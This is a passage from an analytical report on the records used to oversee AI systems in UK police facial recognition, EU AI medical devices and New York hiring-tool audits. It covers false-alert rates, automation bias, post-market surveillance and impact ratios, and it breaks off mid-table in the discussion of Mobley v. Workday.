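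Live systems were in use at 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales in March 2026, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The largest published record is the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a table with one row for each deployment in London. Its rows for 6 January to 31 August 2026 add up as follows:

| Deployments | Size of watchlist | Faces scanned (estimate) | Alerts | Confirmed false alerts | Arrests |
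|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 14,874 to 18,800 | 3,998,060 | 2,372 | 13 | 1,230 |

Deployments have become more frequent. The force carried out 203 in the year to September 2025, with 2,077 alerts and 962 arrests, according to Jacques (2025), *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*.

The force calculates its false alert rate by dividing false alerts by faces scanned, which gives about 0.0003 per cent, or one in 308,000, for these eight months. This is a fair measure of the risk to someone walking past the camera. An officer judging an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are false, which was 0.55 per cent, or one in 182. With about ten alerts per deployment, that is about one false alert every 18 deployments. Such rare errors benefit the public but also encourage automation bias, because an officer who has seen a hundred correct alerts in a row has little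 reason to doubt the next.

Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) is a similar table with one useful difference, in the first row below.

| Item in Article 12(3) | Metropolitan Police | Greater Manchester Police |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end of use | Date and duration | Date, start time and finish time |
| Reference database | Size of the watchlist | Size of the watchlist |
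| Input data that led to a match | Number of alerts only | Number of alerts only |
| People who verified the result | No | No |

According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*, the force creates each watchlist no more than 24 hours before a deployment and deletes it immediately afterwards. Deletion protects the people on the list, and the size of a watchlist does not show who was on it. Someone who complains a month later of having been listed by mistake therefore cannot have the original list checked.

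### Who reviewed an alert, and what they saw

The published tables do not show who reviewed any particular alert. The Home Office's *IE Facial Recognition Policy V2.0*, written for immigration enforcement, describes the usual arrangement, using terms it says other police forces share. An "engagement officer" on the street assesses the alert and decides whether to approach the person, with support from the system's operator "as needed". One person's judgement can therefore be enough, whereas the EU rule requires two people unless the exception applies.

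According to the government's guide *Police use of facial recognition*, an officer who receives an alert compares two images and decides whether they match. Under the immigration policy, the officer must also consider factors relating to the person, the system and the surroundings, which might include a scarf over the face or poor light. The Metropolitan Police's table gives only one of these details, the system's threshold, which was 0.64 at every deployment. A log that met Article 12(3) would include the passer-by's picture, but an investigator would also need the watchlist picture to reconstruct the comparison the officer made.

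It is harder to tell whether the tables include rejected alerts. The London table counts confirmed false alerts but does not show whether an officer dismissed the alert at a glance or stopped the person before discovering the mistake. Both happened in the year to September 2025, when officers did not stop four of the ten people whom the system wrongly flagged, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025).

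The South East Londoner reported that officers held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes after a false alert, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he showed them several identity documents. In a table of this kind, his case and an alert that an officer dismissed in two seconds each count as one in the same column.

The Home Office uses a better format for its own deployments. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026) has separate columns for incorrect alerts and incorrect interventions. If a system produced ten incorrect alerts and officers intervened in three cases, they would not have acted on the other seven. Officers may have lost some of those seven people in the crowd, but the difference between the two counts is still the closest thing in these tables to a measure of whether human review works. The two deployments listed at Holyhead that month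 produced no alerts, so they can't be used to assess human review.

The London table also lists 37 "true alerts unconfirmed" over the eight months and no "false alerts unconfirmed". An alert can remain unresolved for ordinary reasons. Computer Weekly's *Met police deploy facial-recognition technology in Oxford Circus* describes a 2022 case in which officers could not find the person in the crowd. But the table includes no explanation of why every unresolved alert counts as true. If all 37 were false, the number of false alerts would rise from 13 to 50, or 2.1 per cent of all alerts. That is unlikely, but an outsider cannot narrow the range without an entry for each alert.

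Some rows are also inconsistent. The row for King's Cross on 16 May lists three alerts and three arrests but no true or false alerts. This may be a typing error, but checking would again require the individual entries.

### Missed matches

A count of false alerts leaves out the wanted people whom the system failed to recognise. Sussex Police called their system "100 percent" accurate after it scanned 180,000 faces and produced 61 alerts, all of them correct, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. The force could have made the same claim if 100 people on the watchlist had walked past and the system had recognised only 61 of them.

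Human reviewers cannot catch missed matches because they only see alerts. A more detailed log would not help either, since a missed match looks like any other passer-by's face, and the Metropolitan Police delete unmatched faces at once. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that a British Transport Police trial in London scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000 and produced one false match and no direct arrests. These figures are equally consistent with the system missing wanted people and with no wanted people passing through the stations.

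The police reply that independent experts have tested the technology. The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police tested theirs with the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute. This is the right kind of evidence, because a tester who knows which people in a crowd are on the watchlist can count the ones the system misses. In tests of a different product, used by Essex Police, the system recognised 94 per cent of black men on the list but only 86 per cent of white men at one threshold setting, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*.

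A test addresses the objection only for the software version, threshold and conditions it covers. A force could also put some of its own staff on the watchlist, have them walk past the camera during ordinary deployments, and log how many the system recognised. The published tables have no column for such a check.

### What courts and authorities have asked for

In *Bridges* (2020), the best-known British case, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The force pointed out that an officer checked every match. The judges accepted that this was an important safeguard but held that it did not meet the force's equality duty, since people also make mistakes. Even perfect records of the officers' checks would not have made up for the failure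 to investigate bias in the software adequately.

Bias is still difficult to judge from the published figures. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that eight of the ten false alerts in London in the year to September 2025 concerned black people. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Ten cases are too few to settle the matter, which is a reason to record ethnicity consistently over several years. ITPro's *UK police fails ethical tests with "unlawful" facial recognition deployments* reported that a Cambridge University audit in 2022 criticised the force for not recording a demographic breakdown of the stops, searches and arrests that resulted from the system. The 2026 table still has no column for this breakdown.

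A more recent challenge failed in April 2026. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* presents the judgment as confirmation that the force is acting lawfully.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection authority, has reviewed police forces' procedures in a series of audits. ICO (2025) announced the first, of South Wales and Gwent Police. According to Biometric Update's *ICO ‘encouraged’ by UK police facial recognition compliance with data protection law*, that audit covered trained human oversight, data retention and impact assessments, but not the technology itself. The forces received a high level of assurance. The published summary gave few specifics, as Computer Weekly noted, so the public cannot tell whether the auditors followed any alert from the camera to the officer's decision.

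Later audits were more critical. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police had already paused live deployments over possible accuracy and bias problems when the auditors arrived. In August 2026 the ICO reported on five forces and made 107 recommendations. They included clearer senior oversight, better training, and clear records of what personal information forces use, where it comes from and who receives it, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reported better compliance for live systems than for retrospective ones.

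Retrospective searches also led to the most direct official criticism of human review. *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* states that the Home Office asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to investigate because tests had found bias in an algorithm. The inspectors published their report in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, some investigators did not know that a match was "intelligence rather than evidence", and some did not make enough further enquiries before acting on one. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the result and took inappropriate action.

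POST describes a process in which an operator verifies a facial recognition match and passes it to the investigating officers. A log could accurately name both the operator and an investigator even if only the operator checked the face, because the investigator assumed the match had already been confirmed.

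## AI medical devices

AI medical devices use AI for a medical purpose, such as finding a tumour on a scan or predicting which patients will develop sepsis. In the EU they fall under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) or, for laboratory tests, the In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation (IVDR). Most need a notified body's assessment before they go on sale. Both regulations also require manufacturers to carry out post-market surveillance, which is their term for post-market monitoring. Notified bodies therefore already question manufacturers about AI in use, although the AI Act's high-risk duties will not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

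### The notified bodies' questionnaire

*Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024), a questionnaire from Team-NB and IG-NB, is the clearest public account of what notified bodies ask. Team-NB is the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, and IG-NB is its German counterpart. The questions cover a product from the first plans to its withdrawal from the market. They are not binding, and the two associations present them as their view of best practice.

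Nearly all the questions are about whether the manufacturer has a plan, a procedure or a justification for what it does. According to the introduction, an AI device can be safe only if the manufacturer controls every phase of its life. For example, an assessor might ask how the manufacturer would learn that its tool had missed a tumour, and expect a written procedure in reply. None of the questions calls for a hospital's log or the record of an individual diagnosis.

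Team-NB and IG-NB deliberately left the AI Act out of the questionnaire. They noted that the Act's requirements overlap considerably with existing rules and announced a comprehensive revision of the questionnaire. Team-NB's page still offered the first version in June 2026, and no newer one appears to have come out since.

Notified bodies generally refuse to certify a device that keeps learning from its users' data, unless the manufacturer can keep the device within validated limits. Most certified devices therefore have a model that changes only when the manufacturer updates it. If results get worse between updates, the likely causes are changes in the patients, the equipment or the people using the device.

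### Questions about devices in use

Eleven questions deal with post-market surveillance. The manufacturer needs a plan that specifies which data it will collect and evaluate. The plan must also set quality criteria and thresholds for action, especially for reassessing whether the device's benefits outweigh its risks. Other questions cover harm to patients, changes in behaviour, predictable misuse, and whether the device is still state of the art.

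Several questions are specific to machine learning. One is whether data from the field match the data the manufacturer expected or used for training. They would not match if a hospital used a tool trained on adults to examine children. Another is whether the "ground truth", the reference that counts as the correct answer, is still current. The manufacturer must also look for data drift, which is a change in the inputs (for instance, after a hospital buys a new scanner), and concept drift, which is a change in the relationship between inputs and correct answers (for instance, after doctors redefine a disease).

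The manufacturer chooses the measure and the threshold, and these choices largely determine what it notices. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, cites a COVID-19 diagnostic system that researchers followed for 19 weeks. Its score for telling infected from uninfected patients was about 0.70 overall but varied between 0.66 and 0.74 during that period, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A threshold of 0.68 would have triggered action if the manufacturer had checked each part of the period separately, but not if it had checked only the overall score.

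A manufacturer can answer most of these questions before it has any customers, because they concern what the plan contains. The exception is whether the periodic reports that the regulations require are available, which an assessor can check only for products already on the market. Those reports contain the manufacturer's analysis of its data, so the assessor learns from them only what the manufacturer has found out about individual hospitals and included.

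### Blind trust

The questionnaire includes a question on automation bias: whether users "blindly trust the product or check the results". It is in the section on usability validation, where the manufacturer tests before sale whether the intended users can operate the device safely. Related questions cover the users' level of oversight and working conditions such as stress, shift work and frequently changing colleagues. An assessor can therefore ask whether the test represented users working under such conditions, such as a tired radiologist on a night shift.

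Even a realistic test before sale may miss trust that grows over months in which the device is nearly always right, because the test may last a few hours and the participants know that someone is watching them. The post-market part has no equivalent question about trust. The closest question covers "behavioural changes" and misuse. It is broad enough to include a radiologist who no longer looks at the images, but a manufacturer could also read it as referring to the behaviour of the device.

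### How steady figures can hide a failure

In an invented example, a hospital uses an AI tool to look for bleeding in 2,000 head scans a month, 100 of which show a bleed. The tool flags suspected bleeds and drafts a normal report for every other scan. A radiologist is supposed to open the images before signing each report. The tool flags 90 of the 100 bleeds, so its sensitivity, the share of real cases it detects, is 90 per cent. It also flags 95 scans that show no bleed.

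In January, the radiologists open every scan. They dismiss all 95 false alarms and find eight of the ten bleeds that the tool missed. By June, they still open every flagged scan but only a quarter of the others, because the draft reports have almost always been right. As a result, they find only two of the ten bleeds that the tool missed.

| Measure | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds flagged by the tool, out of 100 | 90 | 90 |
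| Further bleeds found by radiologists | 8 | 2 |
| Bleeds nobody found | 2 | 8 |
| Tool's sensitivity according to independent experts | 90% | 90% |
| Tool's sensitivity calculated from signed reports | 92% | 98% |
| Override rate | 5.15% | 4.85% |
| Unflagged scans that radiologists opened | 100% | 25% |

The number of undetected bleeds has quadrupled, but the tool's sensitivity is unchanged. A manufacturer that treats the signed reports as the ground truth would even calculate a higher sensitivity, with 90 of 98 bleeds flagged in January and 90 of 92 in June, because the reports omit the bleeds that nobody found.

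The manufacturer could still give good answers to the questionnaire. Its plan specifies the data it collects (monthly sensitivity) and a threshold (say, 85 per cent). The scanners and patients are much the same as in January, so there is no data drift, and doctors have not changed their definition of a bleed. Participants in the usability test opened the images. Some of the eight missed bleeds may lead to complaints, but only if someone connects a patient's deterioration with a scan that a radiologist signed off as normal.

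The question about misuse could expose the failure if the manufacturer's plan treated signing without opening the images as predictable misuse and included a way to count it. The questionnaire requires neither. The data for that count are probably in the hospital's image viewer, which may come from a different company than the AI tool, so the manufacturer would need the hospital's help to get them.

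The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends that healthcare organisations monitor indicators including override rates and user response times. In this example the override rate hardly moves, because the radiologists still dismiss every false alarm and those dismissals make up most overrides. If the hospital counted only the overrides that added a bleed, it would see them fall from eight to two. The typical time spent on an unflagged scan would also drop sharply. Aggregate figures can therefore reveal the problem if some of them measure the radiologists' work as well as the tool's.

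### The case for assessing processes

Notified bodies nevertheless have good reasons to focus on processes. No log exists before the device is sold. Later, hundreds of hospitals may use it, and one hospital's log entries reveal little about the others. The entries also contain confidential patient data, and an expert would still have to look at the scan again to find a missed bleed.

A manufacturer that checks its data every month can detect problems at many hospitals and keep doing so after each update, while an auditor who reads logs learns about past use of one version at one site. If an assessor asked how the manufacturer would find out that radiologists had stopped opening images, the manufacturer might start tracking this for all its customers.

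However, this works only if the assessor or the manufacturer thinks of the problem. An assessor can reduce the risk of missing it by following a few real cases through the process, for example from a missed bleed at a hospital to the complaint, the manufacturer's analysis and any change to the device. This would require only a handful of log entries and would show whether the procedure works in practice.

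### What *MDCG 2025-6* adds

The AI Act will add logging and human oversight to the requirements for these devices. The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a list of questions and answers, explains how the Act and the device regulations fit together. Member states' representatives endorsed it through the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) and the AI Board, which coordinates work on the AI Act. The document is not legally binding, and it gives the dates that applied before the postponement.

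The document distinguishes two kinds of traceability. The device regulations make a product traceable through the supply chain by a unique identifier. The AI Act adds traceability of how the system functions, which depends on logs of its performance and behaviour. These logs should also help manufacturers detect bias they missed before sale, such as a tool missing more bleeds in women than in men.

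Hospitals, as deployers, will have to share monitoring data with manufacturers only "where relevant", and *MDCG 2025-6* does not specify how often or in what form. It describes the main change to surveillance as the need to detect, where relevant, a device's interactions with other AI systems. This could matter if one tool prioritizes a radiologist's scans and another drafts the reports.

It also warns against equating the AI Act's "deployer" with the "user" in device law. In a hospital, the deployer is normally the institution and the user is the doctor or nurse who operates the device. A hospital could meet its duty to monitor the system with a monthly performance report that doesn't cover how its radiologists work.

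*MDCG 2025-6* treats human oversight as a way of controlling risk and applies the order of priority in device law. The manufacturer should first make the design safe, then add protective measures such as alarms, and only then rely on safety information. By that order, an instruction in the manual telling radiologists to check every image is the weakest option. Software that blocks a signature until someone has opened the images would be stronger, although it could not ensure that they looked carefully.

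A surgeon may be able to override a surgical robot during most of an operation, but according to the document, the software of a highly autonomous robot should not allow intervention at critical moments if this would endanger the patient. A log may therefore show no overrides at those moments because the robot was designed to prevent them.

The notified body might not read the file for a particular device before issuing a certificate. For medium-risk devices, the device regulations let it examine a sample of the manufacturer's technical documentation. It must assess at least one representative device per category for class IIa, and at least one per generic device group for the riskier class IIb. *MDCG 2025-6* confirms that the same rules apply to AI devices. A manufacturer with six similar class IIb tools in one group could therefore get its certificate after the notified body had examined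 the documentation for one of them.

Devices that a hospital develops and uses itself receive less outside scrutiny. If they meet the conditions in device law, no notified body has to assess them. The AI Act then does not classify them as high-risk under its rules for medical devices, so its logging duty does not apply on that basis. The two groups have promised further guidance on these devices because of their possible risks.

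### Pending changes to the device rules

All this may change before August 2028. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that the May 2026 agreement on the Digital Omnibus kept medical technologies under the high-risk requirements. The industry association had wanted manufacturers to meet those requirements through device law alone. *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a commentary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, says that the Commission's separate December 2025 proposal to reform the device regulations would make those regulations the primary framework for medical AI.

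The European Parliament's health committee voted on that reform on 3 December 2026. The same day, TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Some of its members earn money from such checks, so they have an interest in the outcome. An exemption could also remove the Act's logging duty unless device law contained an equivalent.

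Notified bodies have proposed that risk should determine how often they carry out surveillance audits, carry out unannounced audits and sample technical files after certification (Team-NB, *Proposal for risk adaptive surveillance system*, 2026). This could direct more attention to an AI tool with a worrying record, if the notified body knows about the record. RAPS's *Notified bodies call for access to Eudamed* reports that a trade group has asked for notified bodies to have access to the EU's medical device database for this kind of oversight.

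### What hospitals monitor

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions that may be linked to their devices. These reports depend on someone noticing a problem, so the radiologists' use of the device in the example might never lead to a report. The EU's device regulations also require manufacturers to plan and carry out surveillance even if nobody has reported harm. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, states that post-market surveillance of clinical AI is rarely funded and even more rarely mandatory, and that most deployed tools are never systematically re-evaluated.

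American hospitals describe their own monitoring more favourably. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed a national survey for the US health department. Their 2024 results cover 1,587 hospitals that used predictive AI, meaning models that classify people or calculate a risk score.

| What the hospital evaluated | At least some models | All or most models | Did not know |
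|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Performance after introduction | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Only about 3 per cent of hospitals, a figure found by subtracting the other answers, reported that they did not monitor their models after introducing them. Far more respondents did not know, although the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. In 74 per cent of the hospitals, several bodies or people shared responsibility for evaluation, most often a special committee or the heads of departments. Sharing responsibility can bring in more expertise, but it may also explain why some respondents did not know what others at their hospital had checked.

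*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same survey and reports almost the same figures for 2024: 70.7 per cent for accuracy, 56.9 per cent for bias and 58.1 per cent for monitoring after introduction. These correspond to the column for all or most models. The review that cited the COVID-19 system presents the 58.1 per cent as the share of hospitals that did any monitoring, which makes monitoring look less common than the survey suggests.

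Huang and colleagues also found that the share of hospitals that did not know who had developed their models rose from 1.0 per cent in 2023 to 16.8 per cent in 2024. A hospital that does not know the developer can hardly report a problem to the right company or ask it for the logs.

The survey reveals little about human oversight. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* reports that respondents estimated what proportion of their models had been evaluated with local data. These answers do not show what a hospital measured, how often it measured it, or whether clinicians checked the output. The hospital in the example could truthfully have answered "all" in both January and June.

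The percentages may also not apply to AI medical devices in general. Predictive AI includes software for billing and scheduling, which is not a medical device. About half of the hospitals did not respond, and those were more often small, rural and independent. Both research teams weighted the answers to correct for this, but weighting cannot remove differences that they did not measure. For example, the hospitals that did not respond may be the ones with nobody responsible for AI.

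### When clinicians accept or reject AI output

The most informative records of clinicians' decisions come from experiments, because researchers can record what a clinician thought before seeing the AI's recommendation. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made a diagnosis from images of the ear, saw the AI's recommendation and then gave a final diagnosis. The resulting record contains both diagnoses and the AI's recommendation for each of 1,300 assessments.

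The clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's recommendation in 499 assessments. They accepted the recommendation in 395 of these, or 79.2 per cent, and rejected it in the other 104. Their final diagnosis was correct in 95.9 per cent of the assessments where they accepted it and 31.7 per cent of those where they rejected it. Across all 1,300 assessments, the clinicians changed 384 diagnoses from wrong to right after seeing the recommendation, and 46 from right to wrong.

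Accepting the AI's recommendation was usually the better choice in this experiment. Junior residents rejected 48 recommendations and reached the correct diagnosis in only eight of those cases. Professors rejected a larger share, but even they were right in only 11 of 26 such cases. A high override rate would have been a misleading sign of careful oversight here.

This record is especially useful because it includes the clinician's first diagnosis. If it held only the AI's recommendation and the final diagnosis, a reviewer could not tell the 395 cases in which clinicians changed their minds to follow the AI from those in which they had agreed with it from the start. Of the 46 harmful changes, 33 happened after the AI had agreed with a correct first diagnosis, so an analysis of only the cases where the AI disagreed with the first diagnosis would have missed them. Recording a first diagnosis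 takes time, but a hospital could do it for a sample of cases.

Averages can also hide differences between clinicians. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, a small test of software that suggests text for reports, three radiologists accepted 59 per cent of suggestions on average, but their individual rates were 68, 66 and 41 per cent. The third may have been more careful, or may have preferred a different writing style. To find out, someone would have to compare the rejected suggestions with the images.

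The meta-analysis *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* lists how often users overrode different commercial tools for detecting brain bleeds. The rates range from 14.7 to 22.7 per cent but, as with the hiring tool, do not show whether users corrected mistakes or introduced them.

Clinicians can also trust a tool too little. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely. Half trusted the tool when it agreed with them, but only two of the 65 did when it contradicted their first impression. These answers are self-reported, and people may follow a machine more often than they admit. A third of the radiologists also said the extra time spent on false alerts outweighed the tool's benefits. If some of them began to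 dismiss every alert without reading it, the log would show a high override rate even though they were not overseeing the tool.

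## Hiring tools

Employers use hiring tools to score, rank or sort job applicants. New York City was the first place to require independent audits of these tools for bias, and its auditors work almost entirely with aggregate figures. The EU will instead require employers to keep logs. In a large American lawsuit, job applicants have tried to get data about individual applications from the company that sells the software.

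### Which tools New York's law covers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers and employment agencies to use an "automated employment decision tool" unless it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

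The law applies when an employer relies heavily on a simple result, such as a score, category or ranking, from software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques. Under the city's rule, an employer relies heavily on the result if it considers nothing else, gives the result more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person. The law covers early screening as well as the final decision. It does not cover searching a database of CVs for people to invite, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of questions and answers from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law.

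Whether a tool is covered therefore depends on what recruiters do with its output. Suppose two employers buy the same tool. Recruiters at the first give its score more weight than anything else, while recruiters at the second give equal weight to the score and to work experience. Only the first employer needs an audit. The second does not have to keep records showing that its recruiters work this way, so it can avoid the audit just by saying that people make the decisions.

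### The impact ratio

The audit compares groups of applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For each group, the auditor calculates the selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who move forward. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group that does best:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

The city's rule includes an example with invented figures, in which 412 of 797 white applicants move forward (51.7 per cent) and 170 of 390 Black applicants do (43.6 per cent). White applicants have the highest rate of any ethnic group, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 ÷ 51.7, or 0.84.

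Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate further. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection confirms that the law does not require employers to act on a poor result, although laws against discrimination still apply.

If a tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. The scoring rate can hide differences among the highest scorers. If 1,000 people apply, half of them women, and 250 men and 250 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. The 20 highest scores could still all belong to men, and an employer that interviewed only the top 20 would interview no women.

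Ratios for small groups are also unstable. In the city's example, seven of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women move forward, which gives a ratio of 0.79. If one more of the 17 moved forward, the ratio would rise to 0.90. An auditor may leave a group out of the calculation if it makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, as this one does, but must still publish its numbers and justify the exclusion.

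### Recruiters' decisions in the audit

The rule's definition of the selection rate allows an auditor to count either the people who moved forward in the hiring process or the people to whom the tool gave a particular classification. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and the tool recommends 100 of the men and 70 of the women.

| What the auditor counts | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
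| The tool's recommendations | 100 | 70 | 0.70 |
| People who move forward if recruiters confirm every recommendation | 100 | 70 | 0.70 |
| People who move forward if recruiters add 20 women | 100 | 90 | 0.90 |
| People who move forward if recruiters drop 14 of the women | 100 | 56 | 0.56 |

An auditor who counts the tool's recommendations will report a ratio of 0.70 whatever the recruiters do. Counting the people who moved forward includes the recruiters' decisions but doesn't separate their effect from the tool's. A ratio of 0.90 could come from a biased tool that recruiters correct or from a fairer one that they never question. Neither calculation requires a record of who opened an application, how long they spent on it or what they changed. Calculations based on scoring rates don't include the recruiters' decisions.

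The figures an employer publishes may not come mainly from its own data. Auditors can pool data from several employers that use the same tool but may be hiring for different kinds of job. An employer can rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. If there is too little real data, the auditor can use test data, which need not involve any recruiter's decision.

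### Compliance and enforcement

Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and looked for audits and notices from 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audits from 18 employers (5 per cent) and notices from 13 (3 per cent).

These figures do not show what share of employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, may have decided its tool is not covered, or may have put the audit where the students could not find it. The study calls this "null compliance", because an outsider can confirm that an employer complied but not that it failed to.

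Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been reasonably fair, or employers with worse results may have kept them private. Employers plausibly had reason to do so, because a published ratio of 0.6 could help someone sue. Consumer Reports' *New Research* quotes the researchers' view that lawyers may advise companies that ignoring the law is less risky than providing such evidence. Fines are at most $1,500 per violation per day, or a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year by the study's calculation, while a discrimination case can cost far more.

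The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and repeated the department's review of 32 companies that had published audits. This account of the method comes from Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their consultancy sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

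The department had found one problem among the 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and publication. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 per cent of the test calls about hiring tools never reached the department. In one case, the hotline advised the caller to complain to the employer.

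All 32 companies had already published an audit, so this comparison could not measure how many employers use a covered tool without one. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is not very reassuring because it relied mainly on complaints, and most of the test complaints did not reach it.

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to handle complaints better, check annually that audits are up to date, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. The interviews and demonstrations could be the most useful change for human oversight, because an investigator has to find out how recruiters use a tool's scores to know whether the tool is covered. Citing limited resources, the department declined to investigate why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations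 that nobody has reported.

The City of New York's new *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study and a public report on how such tools affect employees. New York State has also recently amended its human rights law on practices that disadvantage a group. According to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, it now matters whether such a practice is a business necessity and whether a less discriminatory one would serve the same purpose. An employer that ignores a poor impact ratio, as Local Law 144 allows, could therefore have to defend its tool under state law.

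### The EU's approach

The AI Act treats most hiring tools as high-risk, including those that target job advertisements, which New York's law does not cover. The Act's duties for employers begin in December 2027 and cover oversight and logs, but not publishing selection rates by group. A European authority will be able to ask for the log entry on one applicant but may have no figures for comparing groups. An applicant in New York can look up an impact ratio, but nothing about their own application.

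How much such an entry explains depends on how the tool matches people to jobs. Punzi and colleagues describe older methods that count shared keywords, newer ones that convert whole texts into lists of numbers and measure their similarity, and language models that judge a match directly. A recruiter can see which keywords raised a score, but has little to check in a similarity of 0.83 between two lists of numbers.

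Punzi and colleagues worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank to turn the Act's requirements for providers into guiding questions, which still need empirical testing. In the hiring process they examine, the tool produces a shortlist and human resources staff make the final decision. If the staff record that decision in a different program, the tool's log may stop at the shortlist, and someone would have to combine the two records to see whether the staff ever departed from the ranking.

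Many employers may not have either record ready. Sharma, in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, reports on readiness assessments at about a dozen organisations that use high-risk systems. The same gaps kept appearing:

- no complete list of the AI systems in use, with human resources staff mentioning only later that they were trying out a screening tool;
- no approved note explaining why a system is or is not high-risk;
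- an organisation chart offered as evidence of human oversight;
- no proof that retention policies cover the AI system's logs, or that anyone knows how to retrieve them;
- no plan for what to do when a system produces risky or unexplained results.

Sharma wants a named reviewer with defined authority, a trigger for intervention, an escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally, instead of the organisation chart. These would be better evidence, although most of them still describe how oversight should work rather than how it works in practice.

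Sharma advises organisations on readiness and so has a commercial interest in finding gaps. The article also gives no count of clients with each gap, and organisations that pay for an assessment may be better or worse prepared than others. Still, employers plausibly lack these records, since the duties have not begun and many employers expect the vendor's documents to be enough.

In *Designing for Ethical AI*, Narayanan (2025) used hiring data to test eight tools that automate the building of machine learning models. Few had built-in ways to monitor deployed models for bias, and it was often impossible to trace what users had done about fairness. An employer that built a screening model with such a tool would have trouble reconstructing its fairness choices later.

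### *Mobley v. Workday*

The American case *Mobley v. Workday* illustrates which records people seek when they believe a hiring tool has treated them unfairly. Workday sells software that employers use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley and three other applicants allege that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court has allowed them to sue Workday as an "agent" of its customers, because those customers may plausibly have delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

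The Deep Dive's *Federal Court Orders Workday to Reveal Employers in AI Hiring Discrimination Case* reports that Mobley received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after applying. A recruiter is unlikely to have read the application by then, but the rejection could have come from an AI score or from a simple rule set by the employer, such as a required licence. Only the software's log for that application could show which caused the rejection.

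The court told Workday to propose a timetable for identifying the customers that had switched on certain AI features. The plaintiffs also wanted data about the tools' effects. On 29 May 2026 a judge ruled on several requests, and *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) summarises the decision.

| What the plaintiffs sought | Decision | Reason |
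|---|---|---|
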